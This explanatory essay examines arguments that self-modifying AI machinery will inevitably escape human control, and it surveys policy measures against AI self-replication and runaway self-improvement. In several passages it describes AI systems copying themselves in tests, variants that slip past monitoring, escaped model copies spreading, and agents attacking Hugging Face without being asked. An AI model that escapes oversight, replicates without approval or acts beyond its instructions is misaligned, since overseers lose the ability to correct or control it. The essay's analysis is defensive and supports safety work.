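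### A risk or a certainty?

Ellen defends two claims. The weaker one, which he calls uncontainability, is that nobody can guarantee that the chance of human extinction will stay below any reasonable limit. The stronger one, convergence, is that this chance approaches certainty for as long as the machinery exists.

The difference is easy to see if h₁ is the chance of extinction in the first century, h₂ the chance in the second if people survive the first, and so on. The chance that people survive all of them is

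(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)…

If the risk of extinction stays at 1 per cent per century, people's chance of surviving falls to about 37 per cent after 100 centuries and goes on falling towards zero. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, they have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. Extinction is certain only if the risks add up without limit. Landry and Ellen therefore have to show that control can never improve fast enough to make the total finite, not just that some risk always remains.

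They also think it would happen fairly soon. Landry estimates that self-sufficient machinery would take less than 500 years to destroy life across the Earth's ecosystems. Ellen expects this to be much faster than biological evolution because the machinery would begin with working code and factories, copy code very quickly, and make new hardware in days or months. It would also have more to change, because the Earth's present conditions are further from what machines need than from what living things need. These are general reasons to expect speed, and he does not derive the 500-year figure from them. For extinction to be 99 per cent likely within 500 years, the risk would have to average about 0.9 per cent a year, and he does not show why it should be that high instead of a hundredth as much.

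### How much control is enough?

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), posted under the name Will, divides the argument into nine steps and claims only that it is plausible. The fifth step is that an AI would need more control to preserve its goals than any system could have. Most of the dispute is about this step, and the argument's defenders agree that it is the main crux.

Ellen describes control as a loop in which a system detects what is happening, models it, simulates what will happen next, compares the result with its goal, and corrects the difference. Each stage has limits. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, and small errors in a simulation can grow until it is useless. Will contrasts a gas, whose pressure is predictable because the movements of its molecules average out, with three bodies orbiting one another, whose paths soon depart from any forecast. The world as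 a whole may be more like the three bodies.

The losses also multiply. If each of the five stages works for 90 per cent of effects, the whole loop works for only about 59 per cent of them. This sounds disastrous for control, but control can be very incomplete and still be sufficient. Suppose that a variant part leaves 1 + s copies for every copy an ordinary part leaves, and that the control system removes a fraction d of the variants in each generation. The variant spreads only if

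(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1.

With d = 0.59, control can hold back any variant that leaves fewer than about 2.4 copies for every copy the ordinary version leaves. A slow leak that prevents rust would hardly give a part such a large advantage.

This assumes that the control system's mistakes are random. If it always misses the same variants, d is zero for those variants and any advantage is enough for them to spread. Ellen argues that control would favour such variants, because it removes the ones it can detect and leaves room for the rest. The organisms that played dead in Avida did spread this way.

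A variant cannot take over the world while remaining rare. One that starts as one part in a billion, with an advantage of 1 per cent per generation, needs about 1,600 generations to become one part in a hundred. By then it would be using a noticeable share of the energy and materials, and a competent AI would have had a long time to check where these were going. Ofria eventually caught his organisms by tracking how fast they reproduced. Landry and Ellen could reply that the harm might come from thousands of variants that each stay rare. That is possible, but they would need to explain why the variants' effects should add up instead of partly cancelling out.

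Will's comparison with cancer suggests a better argument for their side. The immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous. It evolved to do so because cancer kills its host, whereas growth-oriented machine parts might help the whole machinery survive. Natural selection would then favour growth in both the parts and the whole, and only the AI's original goals would oppose it. This would make control harder, but nobody has the numbers needed to estimate how much harder.

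Another defender of the argument cites a Boeing airliner that lost a door panel in flight, even though the company had increased its safety checks after two earlier crashes. Small mistakes had combined in a way that none of the checks covered. The case shows that careful control can fail, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that failures must accumulate, since investigators found the cause and engineers could fix it.

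### Copying without errors

Evolution also needs heritable variation, and computers can prevent nearly all of it. Suppose that three computers store the same instruction and that each has a chance p = 0.001 of storing it wrongly. If they follow the majority, they make a mistake only when at least two are wrong, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003.

Five computers would reduce it to about one in 100 million. Checksums, short numbers calculated from a file's contents, are even more effective, because a system can delete any copy whose checksum doesn't match the original's. A random error has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of getting past a good 256-bit checksum.

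Ellen published part of his argument separately as *The convergent dynamic we missed* (2023), and a commenter there used this point against him. The commenter suggested that an AI could run many copies of itself that kept checking one another's entire software and switched off any copy that had changed. The commenter thought practically no corrupted copy would then survive until the end of the universe. The commenter is right about random errors in stored code.

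Majority votes are less reliable when the computers can fail together. If a shared design fault affects all three computers in one case in 10,000, the error rate cannot fall below 0.0001, more than 30 times the figure above. Adding more computers of the same design would not lower that minimum.

Ellen's main answer is that the relevant variation lies in physical parts and their surroundings, as well as in code. A machine can restore a stored bit because the bit has one correct value. The combined effects of thousands of automated factories have no such value, and no factory can make perfect copies of hardware. A learning system also has to change its own code in response to what it encounters. A checksum can confirm that a file is unchanged, but it can't distinguish a good change from a bad one.

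The point about learning is the strongest part of this answer. An AI could perhaps keep its goals in a part that never changed, like the locked copies in Harris's theory, and learn only in the rest. It is unclear whether this would work, because current models store their knowledge and behavior in the same weights. It would also help little if the fixed goals depended on learned concepts that drifted.

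Physical variation is less of a problem than Ellen suggests, because most of it is not heritable. A scratch on one chip does not appear on the next, since the factory makes both from the same design. A valve's leak spreads only if something makes later valves leak too, such as a worn tool that shapes every valve, or an automatic designer that copies whatever has broken down least. A controller could replace the tool or inspect the designer's changes.

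Papale and colleagues' simulation of selection without reproduction could give Ellen some support. A factory, like the units in that simulation, might mark its surroundings in ways that led to more factories of the same kind. But the simulation did not establish whether new traits could build up this way, and Landry and Ellen's argument requires new effects to build up for centuries while the code that runs the machinery stays under careful control.

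### Could machines restrain themselves?

The most persistent critic in the comments on *The Control Problem*, identified only as Mitchell, accepts that machines' physical needs would put pressure on their evolution, but denies that this pressure must always prevail. He argues that parents toilet-train their children, so perhaps people could give an AI a similar instinct against pollution. He adds that most Hindus in India do not eat cows, although they easily could, so perhaps a whole civilisation of machines could leave the Earth alone.

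Ellen replies that children depend on their parents and descend from many generations who benefited from listening to their own parents, while self-sufficient AI would not depend on people. Mitchell answers that alignment research is meant to build into AI what evolution gave children. Ellen agrees with that aim but doubts that the design would last once the machinery began to change itself.

Ellen says of the cow example that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, and that people and cows are both mammals that need much the same environment. The objection about age is odd, because Ellen also cites an estimate of 500 years, but it makes more sense if time is counted in generations. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, and machinery that replaced its parts every month would go through that many in about 13 years. Another commenter suggested that the custom may have survived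 because it is useful, since a family without land can let its cow graze on other people's. If so, the custom is weaker evidence that a culture can resist its own interests.

Ellen also argues that restraint would have to be almost universal, because if even a small part of the machine population kept expanding, the restraint of the others would not save anyone. The arithmetic supports him where restraint is voluntary. If one machine in a million belongs to a kind that expands freely, and this kind grows 5 per cent a year faster than the others, it will outnumber them after about 280 years.

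However, societies rarely rely on voluntary restraint alone. They also stop people who break the rules, and machines that limited their own growth could likewise stop those that did not. As in the valve example, the restrained majority would have to remove expanding machines faster than they multiply, which is a much weaker requirement than having every machine obey. A single authority over all AI might make this easier, but rivals who watched one another could do it too. Mitchell also suggests using many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen thinks this works for aircraft because their software stays the same, but would not work for machinery whose functions keep changing.

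A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Control Problem* expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage over all others, and wants to make sure it steers the world towards good outcomes. Such an advantage would remove competition between rival AI systems, but it would not by itself answer Landry and Ellen, who also expect selection to act among the parts within one system.

Several commenters point out that an aligned AI that found the argument convincing could also shut itself down before it did any harm. Defenders reply that the AI might not stay aligned long enough to make that decision, or might conclude that alignment was impossible and pursue something else. But if evolution needs something like 500 years to do its damage, a very capable AI with good goals should have plenty of time to notice the danger. To avoid this objection, defenders would have to claim that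 the AI's goals would change within months or years, which is a different and much stronger claim.

### Do machines need a deadly environment?

The last step, from machine needs to human extinction, gets the least attention. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* says it is uncontroversial that machines and living things are incompatible, and cites the heat and poisonous chemicals used in making chips. Yet people work in chip factories and live near them, because the heat and chemicals stay inside the equipment. Manufacturers have their own reasons to keep them there, since escaped heat wastes energy and stray chemicals ruin chips. A machine civilisation would presumably have the same reasons.

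Machines might still benefit from changes to the Earth as a whole. For instance, oxygen and water corrode metal, so machinery could do better with less of both. But removing the oxygen from the atmosphere would be an enormous task, and painting the machines would be easier. A machine that helped to remove oxygen would use its own resources while every other machine shared the benefit, so selection among machines would tend to work against it, as with general benefits in Lo and Zhao's model. A change that took no extra effort because it was a by-product of something useful would not have this disadvantage.

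Sheer growth is a more convincing danger. People use about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If machinery increased that by 3 per cent a year using nuclear power, then after about 220 years the waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. That would warm the planet by at least 6 °C, even without any greenhouse gases, and another century of growth would make it far hotter. Continued growth could therefore kill people well within Landry's 500 years, even if machines needed no conditions that people cannot survive.

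But this version no longer depends on the substrate, since a human economy that grew at the same rate would produce the same heat. The heating also has a limit, because chips work badly when they are hot. Mitchell adds that machines could expand into the rest of the solar system. Ellen compares this to hoping that an invasive species in Australia will decide to move to another island, and he is right that some machines would probably stay on Earth. Whether those machines would then grow without limit depends, as before, on restraint.

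The commenter on *The convergent dynamic we missed* also suggests that an AI could move to biological computers and so come to need the same environment as people. Ellen replies that such a system would no longer count as artificial in his sense and would lack many of the abilities people expect of AI. The first point protects the argument only by narrowing it. AI that runs on living tissue may be unlikely, but a proof that all advanced AI must be fatal would have to cover it.

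### What a proof would require

To establish that extinction is certain, Landry and Ellen would have to show all of the following for every possible design of self-sufficient AI:

- Some effects that help machinery persist always escape control, however good the control becomes.
- Later parts inherit the causes of these effects, so the effects can build up over many generations.
- They build up faster than the AI, or anyone else, can remove them once they become noticeable.
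- They lead to conditions that people cannot survive anywhere, and nothing stops them earlier.

Ellen compares the control of AI to perpetual motion and other goals that science has shown to be impossible. He also lists known limits on measurement, prediction and computation that may apply to AI. These limits support at most the first half of the first condition. They show that control is never complete, which his critics accept, and Ellen himself writes that what matters is whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary. Problems that have no perfect solution often have one that is good enough. One of his examples is a theorem that distributed databases cannot be both perfectly consistent and always available when parts of the network lose contact, but banks and websites use such databases every day. A commenter similarly argues that researchers had solved easier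 versions of many of the problems on his list.

Nobody involved claims to have a mathematical proof. When a reader of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* asked for a link to the proof of the fifth step, the reply did not supply one, but explained at length why the reasoning takes so much patience to convey. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, the description of a project that Ellen leads, says that no theorem in mathematical notation yet proves the weaker claim of uncontainability from sound empirical premises. The project aims to construct one with the help of Anders Sandberg, a researcher well known in Oxford for his work on the distant future. Explaining the model to him took eight hours. Its name refers to hash functions, whose output changes unpredictably whenever the input changes slightly, and the aim is to examine how closely an AI's effects on the world resemble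 that.

Even if the project succeeded, it would prove only that nobody can guarantee safety, not that extinction is certain. The newer formal models by Harris and by Lo and Zhao do not fill this gap, because they leave out the physical side effects that Landry and Ellen rely on.

Ellen thinks even the weaker claim is reason enough never to build self-sufficient AI, because people cannot learn from an experiment that kills them. Mitchell rejects the claim of inevitability but finds the scenario plausible, and thinks it could support a case that building such AI is unwise. Will concludes that AI needs to stay safe at a large scale and over a long time, as well as when people first use it. Almost all safety tests companies run today examine a model before or shortly after its release, so they provide very little evidence about its safety at large scale or over a long time.

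## What measures could preserve human selection?

A safety test before release affects only one step in the evolution of AI. People could also control how AI systems reproduce, track what successors inherit, change which systems succeed, or slow the whole process. Researchers and companies have proposed measures of each kind, but governments require very few of them.

### Controlling reproduction

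Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give priority to controlling AI reproduction. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want humans to have centralised control over it that is "absolute and complete". They argue that weaker control will select most strongly for traits that help AI escape it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Complete control is very hard once many people have a model's weights. Suppose each holder has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting a copy escape. With five holders, the chance of at least one escape is about 5 per cent per year, and with 1,000 holders an escape is practically certain. Complete control therefore seems incompatible with publishing the weights of any model that can copy itself, and developers have already published some, such as Qwen3.6-27B.

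Imperfect control can still be useful, because an escaped copy matters much less if its line dies out. If each escaped copy makes R further copies on average, and R is below 1, a single escape leads to an average of R/(1 − R) further copies in total. That is one copy if R is 0.5 and nine if R is 0.9, but there is no limit once R reaches 1. People can lower R even after an escape, by securing vulnerable machines and removing copies quickly. Selection has little effect on a short-lived line of nearly identical copies, although Müller and colleagues are right that the survivors will tend to be the copies that are best at escaping.

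An earlier proposal, *Robot Evolution* (2021), would let robots reproduce only in one or a few central facilities, where people could count them, limit daily production, test new ones before releasing them, and shut the facilities down to stop evolution. This suits robots because each one needs a body that someone has to build. The closest equivalent for AI is a large data centre, but while the biggest models can hardly run anywhere else, small ones can.

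In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of "red lines". Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao among the signatories. Under the first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

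If this rule is read literally, AI has already broken it, since several systems have copied themselves in tests without human help. If the rule covers only what AI may do outside such tests, its effect depends largely on what counts as approval. People cannot approve every copy when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. But if one signature could cover a year of copying and self-modification, humans would keep very little influence over selection.

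A workable version might let a company approve a budget for routine copies but require a separate decision for every successor with new weights or code. This would not always be a heavy burden. AIDE², the system that rewrites an AI research agent, accepted only seven rewrites in eight days. A person could have reviewed each of them, though it is less certain that the reviewer would have understood them.

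To enforce the red lines, the signatories want governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would have access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met a common standard. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. Trade gives countries a reason to cooperate without a world government, but only if the largest markets join. Registering training runs would miss the Darwin Gödel Machine, which improved its agents without changing any weights, so the capability threshold would have to catch systems like it.

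### Keeping pedigrees

Animal breeders keep pedigrees partly to trace a defect to the ancestor it came from. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want people to treat model variants as genetic material. Rana and Singh would put this into practice by requiring developers of high-impact AI agents to record the lineage of their prompts, memories, tools, reward models and deployment settings. Developers would also have to record the lineage of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, and merges, which combine the weights of several models.

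Such records would make recalls possible. If every variant has three successors, a fault in one variant can reach 39 descendants within three generations. A developer that has the variants' pedigree knows which 39 to examine and does not have to test everything it runs.

Pedigrees could also help explain why a trait is becoming more or less common. Suppose a company's agents are getting less honest about their mistakes. If the company knows how many copies each version left, and how each version differed from its parent, it can calculate both terms of Price's equation. It might find that customers prefer the less honest versions, in which case it needs to change what it rewards. Or it might find that each new version loses some honesty during training. Changing the training would then help more than choosing more carefully among finished models.

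Some inheritance leaves no record, however. A model can pick up traits from text that another model wrote, and a company that trains on web text may not know which models wrote it. People who modify published weights at home can also ignore the rules. Pedigrees would therefore be most reliable inside large companies, which have staff to keep the records and something to lose if an inspector finds them missing.

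### Measuring whether AI can evolve

Regulators cannot demand all this for every chatbot, so they need a way to identify systems that are close to evolving by themselves. Rana and Singh propose an "evolvability risk assessment", based on the five properties they list in their letter. They would ask "Can this system become a lineage?" instead of how capable it is.

The assessment applies to a whole deployment, because a model that cannot evolve in a chat window may be able to do so with a permanent memory, its own tools and access to cloud computers. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. The system can also combine these rewrites with updates to the underlying model.

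They would then tie permission to release a system to these conditions:

- The system cannot obtain cloud computing by itself.
- It cannot deploy itself without supervision.
- Every variant has a digital signature, which someone can revoke.
- It runs in a closed-off environment.
- Someone independent keeps a log of its riskiest actions.
- It passes shutdown tests that people have specified in advance, including tests in unfamiliar conditions.

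Rana and Singh call these thresholds, but they give no numbers. They also do not settle how many of the five properties should trigger the conditions, which matters because a customer may be able to give a system with four of them the fifth by making one change. One useful number might be R, the average number of further copies that each copy makes without a human decision. Testers could estimate R in a closed environment, though the estimate would depend heavily on how realistic that environment was.

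The conditions also mainly address AI that escapes or spreads by itself. An ordinary family of models could meet all six even if AI wrote every variant and a faulty evaluator chose among them. To detect that loss of human selection, regulators would also need to know how strongly people select among candidate models.

### Changing what succeeds

People can influence which AI systems succeed without approving individual copies. Müller and colleagues want to alter selection pressures so that deception and loss of control become disadvantages. Rewards for helpful AI can help, but Lo and Zhao's model suggests that they work only if they go mainly to the systems that help. A government could do this by buying only from developers whose models had passed independent tests.

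Governments can also make harmful AI more expensive. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), by the economist Robin Hanson, argues that companies and their customers bear most of the losses when an AI system misbehaves, so they already have good reason to test it. Where a failure could hurt outsiders more than the company responsible, Hanson would extend liability law and perhaps require companies to hold enough insurance.

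Insurance matters because a company cannot pay more in damages than it has. Suppose a company with assets of $50 billion releases a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected payment is at most $0.5 billion, so it bears at most a twentieth of the risk it creates. An insurer would charge more for riskier systems, which would give the company a reason to make them safer before an accident. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, and there have been none of this kind, and few insurers could cover a trillion-dollar loss.

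The standard of liability also affects what gets selected. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Dario Amodei's view that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying other AI laws should not protect them. A careful developer would pay nothing under this rule even if its system did harm, so the rule selects against careless development more than against harmful traits. Making developers pay for all the harm their systems cause would select against those traits more directly, though it might also discourage useful AI. Under either rule, a court case can take years, during which a company may release several generations of models.

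Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

People also select AI systems through what they buy, and they will do less of this if they lose their wages to AI. Hanson suggests insurance that would pay out only if AI suddenly took most jobs. A worldwide portfolio of assets that AI needs, such as hardware, energy and land, would fund the payouts. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists wage insurance and capital accounts among Anthropic's proposals. These ideas are mainly meant to protect incomes, but they would also keep people buying, so AI companies would still want to please them. Hanson's insurance would not help with the slow decline that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because it would pay out only after a sudden loss of jobs.

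### Slowing down so that testing can keep up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons are that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He links the essay's goal to that of an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. He distinguishes pacing from a halt, since training would continue but companies would take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it.

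He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could hardly act or deceive, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models do both well enough to be worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The evolutionary case for pacing is that testing must keep up with variation. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure, ideally repeated after every important change. AIDE² proposed about 12 rewrites a day, so testing each one this thoroughly would take about 360,000 tests a day.

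Suppose the number of changes grows eightfold each year, while people's capacity to test them only doubles. If they can test everything now, they will be able to test a quarter of the changes in a year and about 6 per cent in two. A two-year pause in making changes would give testers four times the capacity they needed when work resumed, but the number of changes would catch up after only one more year. A lasting limit that ties the number of changes to testing capacity would avoid this problem. Faster automatic tests would raise that limit, provided people could trust them.

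Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* describes such a limit for individual companies. Each company would work out how fast it could safely improve its models with its current procedures, and promise not to go faster. It could break the promise if keeping it meant falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is understandable, but nearly every company thinks it is more careful than its rivals, so the limit would hold only if someone else decided which company was less cautious.

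Amodei's first step could supply such a judge. He wants every leading AI company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. The evaluators would check both the finished models and how the company trains them. His second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed. They will need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

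Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Mowshowitz praises the commitment but reports that neither company has given evaluators access to everything an employee can see, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious weakness because evaluators cannot check what is being selected if the hidden parts include the scores used in training.

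In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposes that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. But he rejects a complete stop because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and believes people can build it safely. The biggest question in this debate, according to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, is whether to restrict the use of AI to design better AI.

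Some doubt that the companies want to slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who thinks Amodei wants to keep going at full speed. Anthropic had said that a slowdown would need all the leading companies and a credible way to prove that they had slowed. These conditions make sense, but they let each company keep going until the others agree.

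Governments have been less receptive to a slowdown than the companies have. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it does not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Amodei has since welcomed an agreement between the two countries on a hotline for AI incidents, a much smaller step than a joint limit on the pace of AI development.

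### What the law requires

As of late 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States appears to have a general law that requires human approval before an AI system copies or improves itself. Existing laws mostly require companies to assess risks and report on them.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to preserving human selection. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Act's introductory text mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. But a developer that has assessed this risk does not need permission for each successor. Rana and Singh object that such frameworks do not identify when a system becomes a population that can evolve.

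California's SB 53 law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for this law separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that companies can satisfy a reporting rule without letting it guide what they do.

US federal rules require less. In June, Amodei's request for mandatory testing for loss of control and automated AI research went beyond Trump's executive order on AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September, supports outside checks but is voluntary. Amodei's speed limits were still a proposal in November.

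| Measure | Does the law require it? | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval for copying and self-improvement | No | The Beijing statement, which binds nobody |
| Lineage records | Partly | EU rules on documenting models, which fall short of a full pedigree |
| Evolvability assessment | No | Broader risk assessments in the EU and California |
| Payment for harm | Yes, in many cases | Ordinary liability law, without a general duty to insure against AI harm |
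| Embedded evaluators | No | Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Speed limits on self-improvement | No | Amodei's proposal |

The strictest binding rules that affect the copying of AI may be US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. They limit how many copies of a large model people there can run. But they are meant to preserve an American lead, and they don't affect which traits American companies select.

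### A single authority over evolution

All these measures have gaps between companies or countries, and competition rewards whoever exploits those gaps. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that under some conditions only global coordination could close them. He was writing about the long-term future of intelligent life in general, and warned that evolution might favour beings that give up anything that does not help them compete, such as play, art and perhaps even consciousness. Beings that kept these things would spend resources on them and gradually lose ground. He proposed changing what makes a being successful, through a policy that nobody could escape.

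This would require what Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would all qualify.

A simple example shows why partial coordination might not be enough. Suppose an authority covers 95 per cent of AI activity and makes those systems spend a tenth of their resources on things that people value. The remaining 5 per cent spend everything on growth. If nothing else holds them back, they will make up half of all AI activity after about 28 generations. The authority could prevent this by denying the uncovered systems chips and electricity, but that would mean exercising power well beyond its own members.

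Such power is dangerous because an authority that can prevent any threat to its supremacy can also prevent opposition. If a tyrant took it over, people would have nowhere else to go. Its mistakes would also be harder to correct. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection can eventually repair the damage from a wrong target, but only if some lineage with the right behaviour survives. A singleton with the wrong target could eliminate every such lineage. If the singleton were an AI that people could not overrule, people would already have lost the influence it was meant to protect.

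A narrower agreement would carry less of this risk. Governments could jointly forbid the release of self-replicating AI, for example, without giving anyone authority over the rest of technology or culture. Such a ban would not prevent the slow loss of everything uncompetitive, which worries Bostrom, but it would leave countries free to try different rules and learn from one another's mistakes.

### Has any generation controlled its successors?

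Hanson doubts that people could have kept control of the future even without AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, published on Overcoming Bias, he assumes that human culture can change enormously, that it has changed roughly as fast as technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than 50-fold within a century or so. At 50 times the present rate, a decade would bring as much cultural change as 500 years do now. People alive today could then live alongside more powerful human descendants who did not share their values. Hanson concludes that fear of AI is mostly fear of change.

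He also thinks people would make poor use of a power to stop change. In his view, most people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood them in advance, as they did with nuclear energy. He allows that a worldwide authority that permitted only widely approved changes might be worth considering, but he does not see AI as the basic reason for having one.

Hanson is right that no generation has decided what its descendants would value, but having little control is different from having none. People also fear worse things from AI than a change in values. A reader of his blog replied that superhuman AI might wipe people out, as people have wiped out many less intelligent species. Hanson answers that human descendants might also kill earlier generations, and that people who expect AI to share far fewer of their values cannot really explain why.

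Along with culture, human descendants inherit the need for air, food, a mild climate and care in childhood. These needs limit how far a human society can change without harming its own members. AI does not inherit these needs, so people would have to build similar limits into it or impose them from outside.

The distinction between fear of AI and fear of change may also matter less than Hanson suggests. If AI is the main reason technology and the economy speed up, slowing AI would slow the cultural change he describes and give each generation more time to influence the next.
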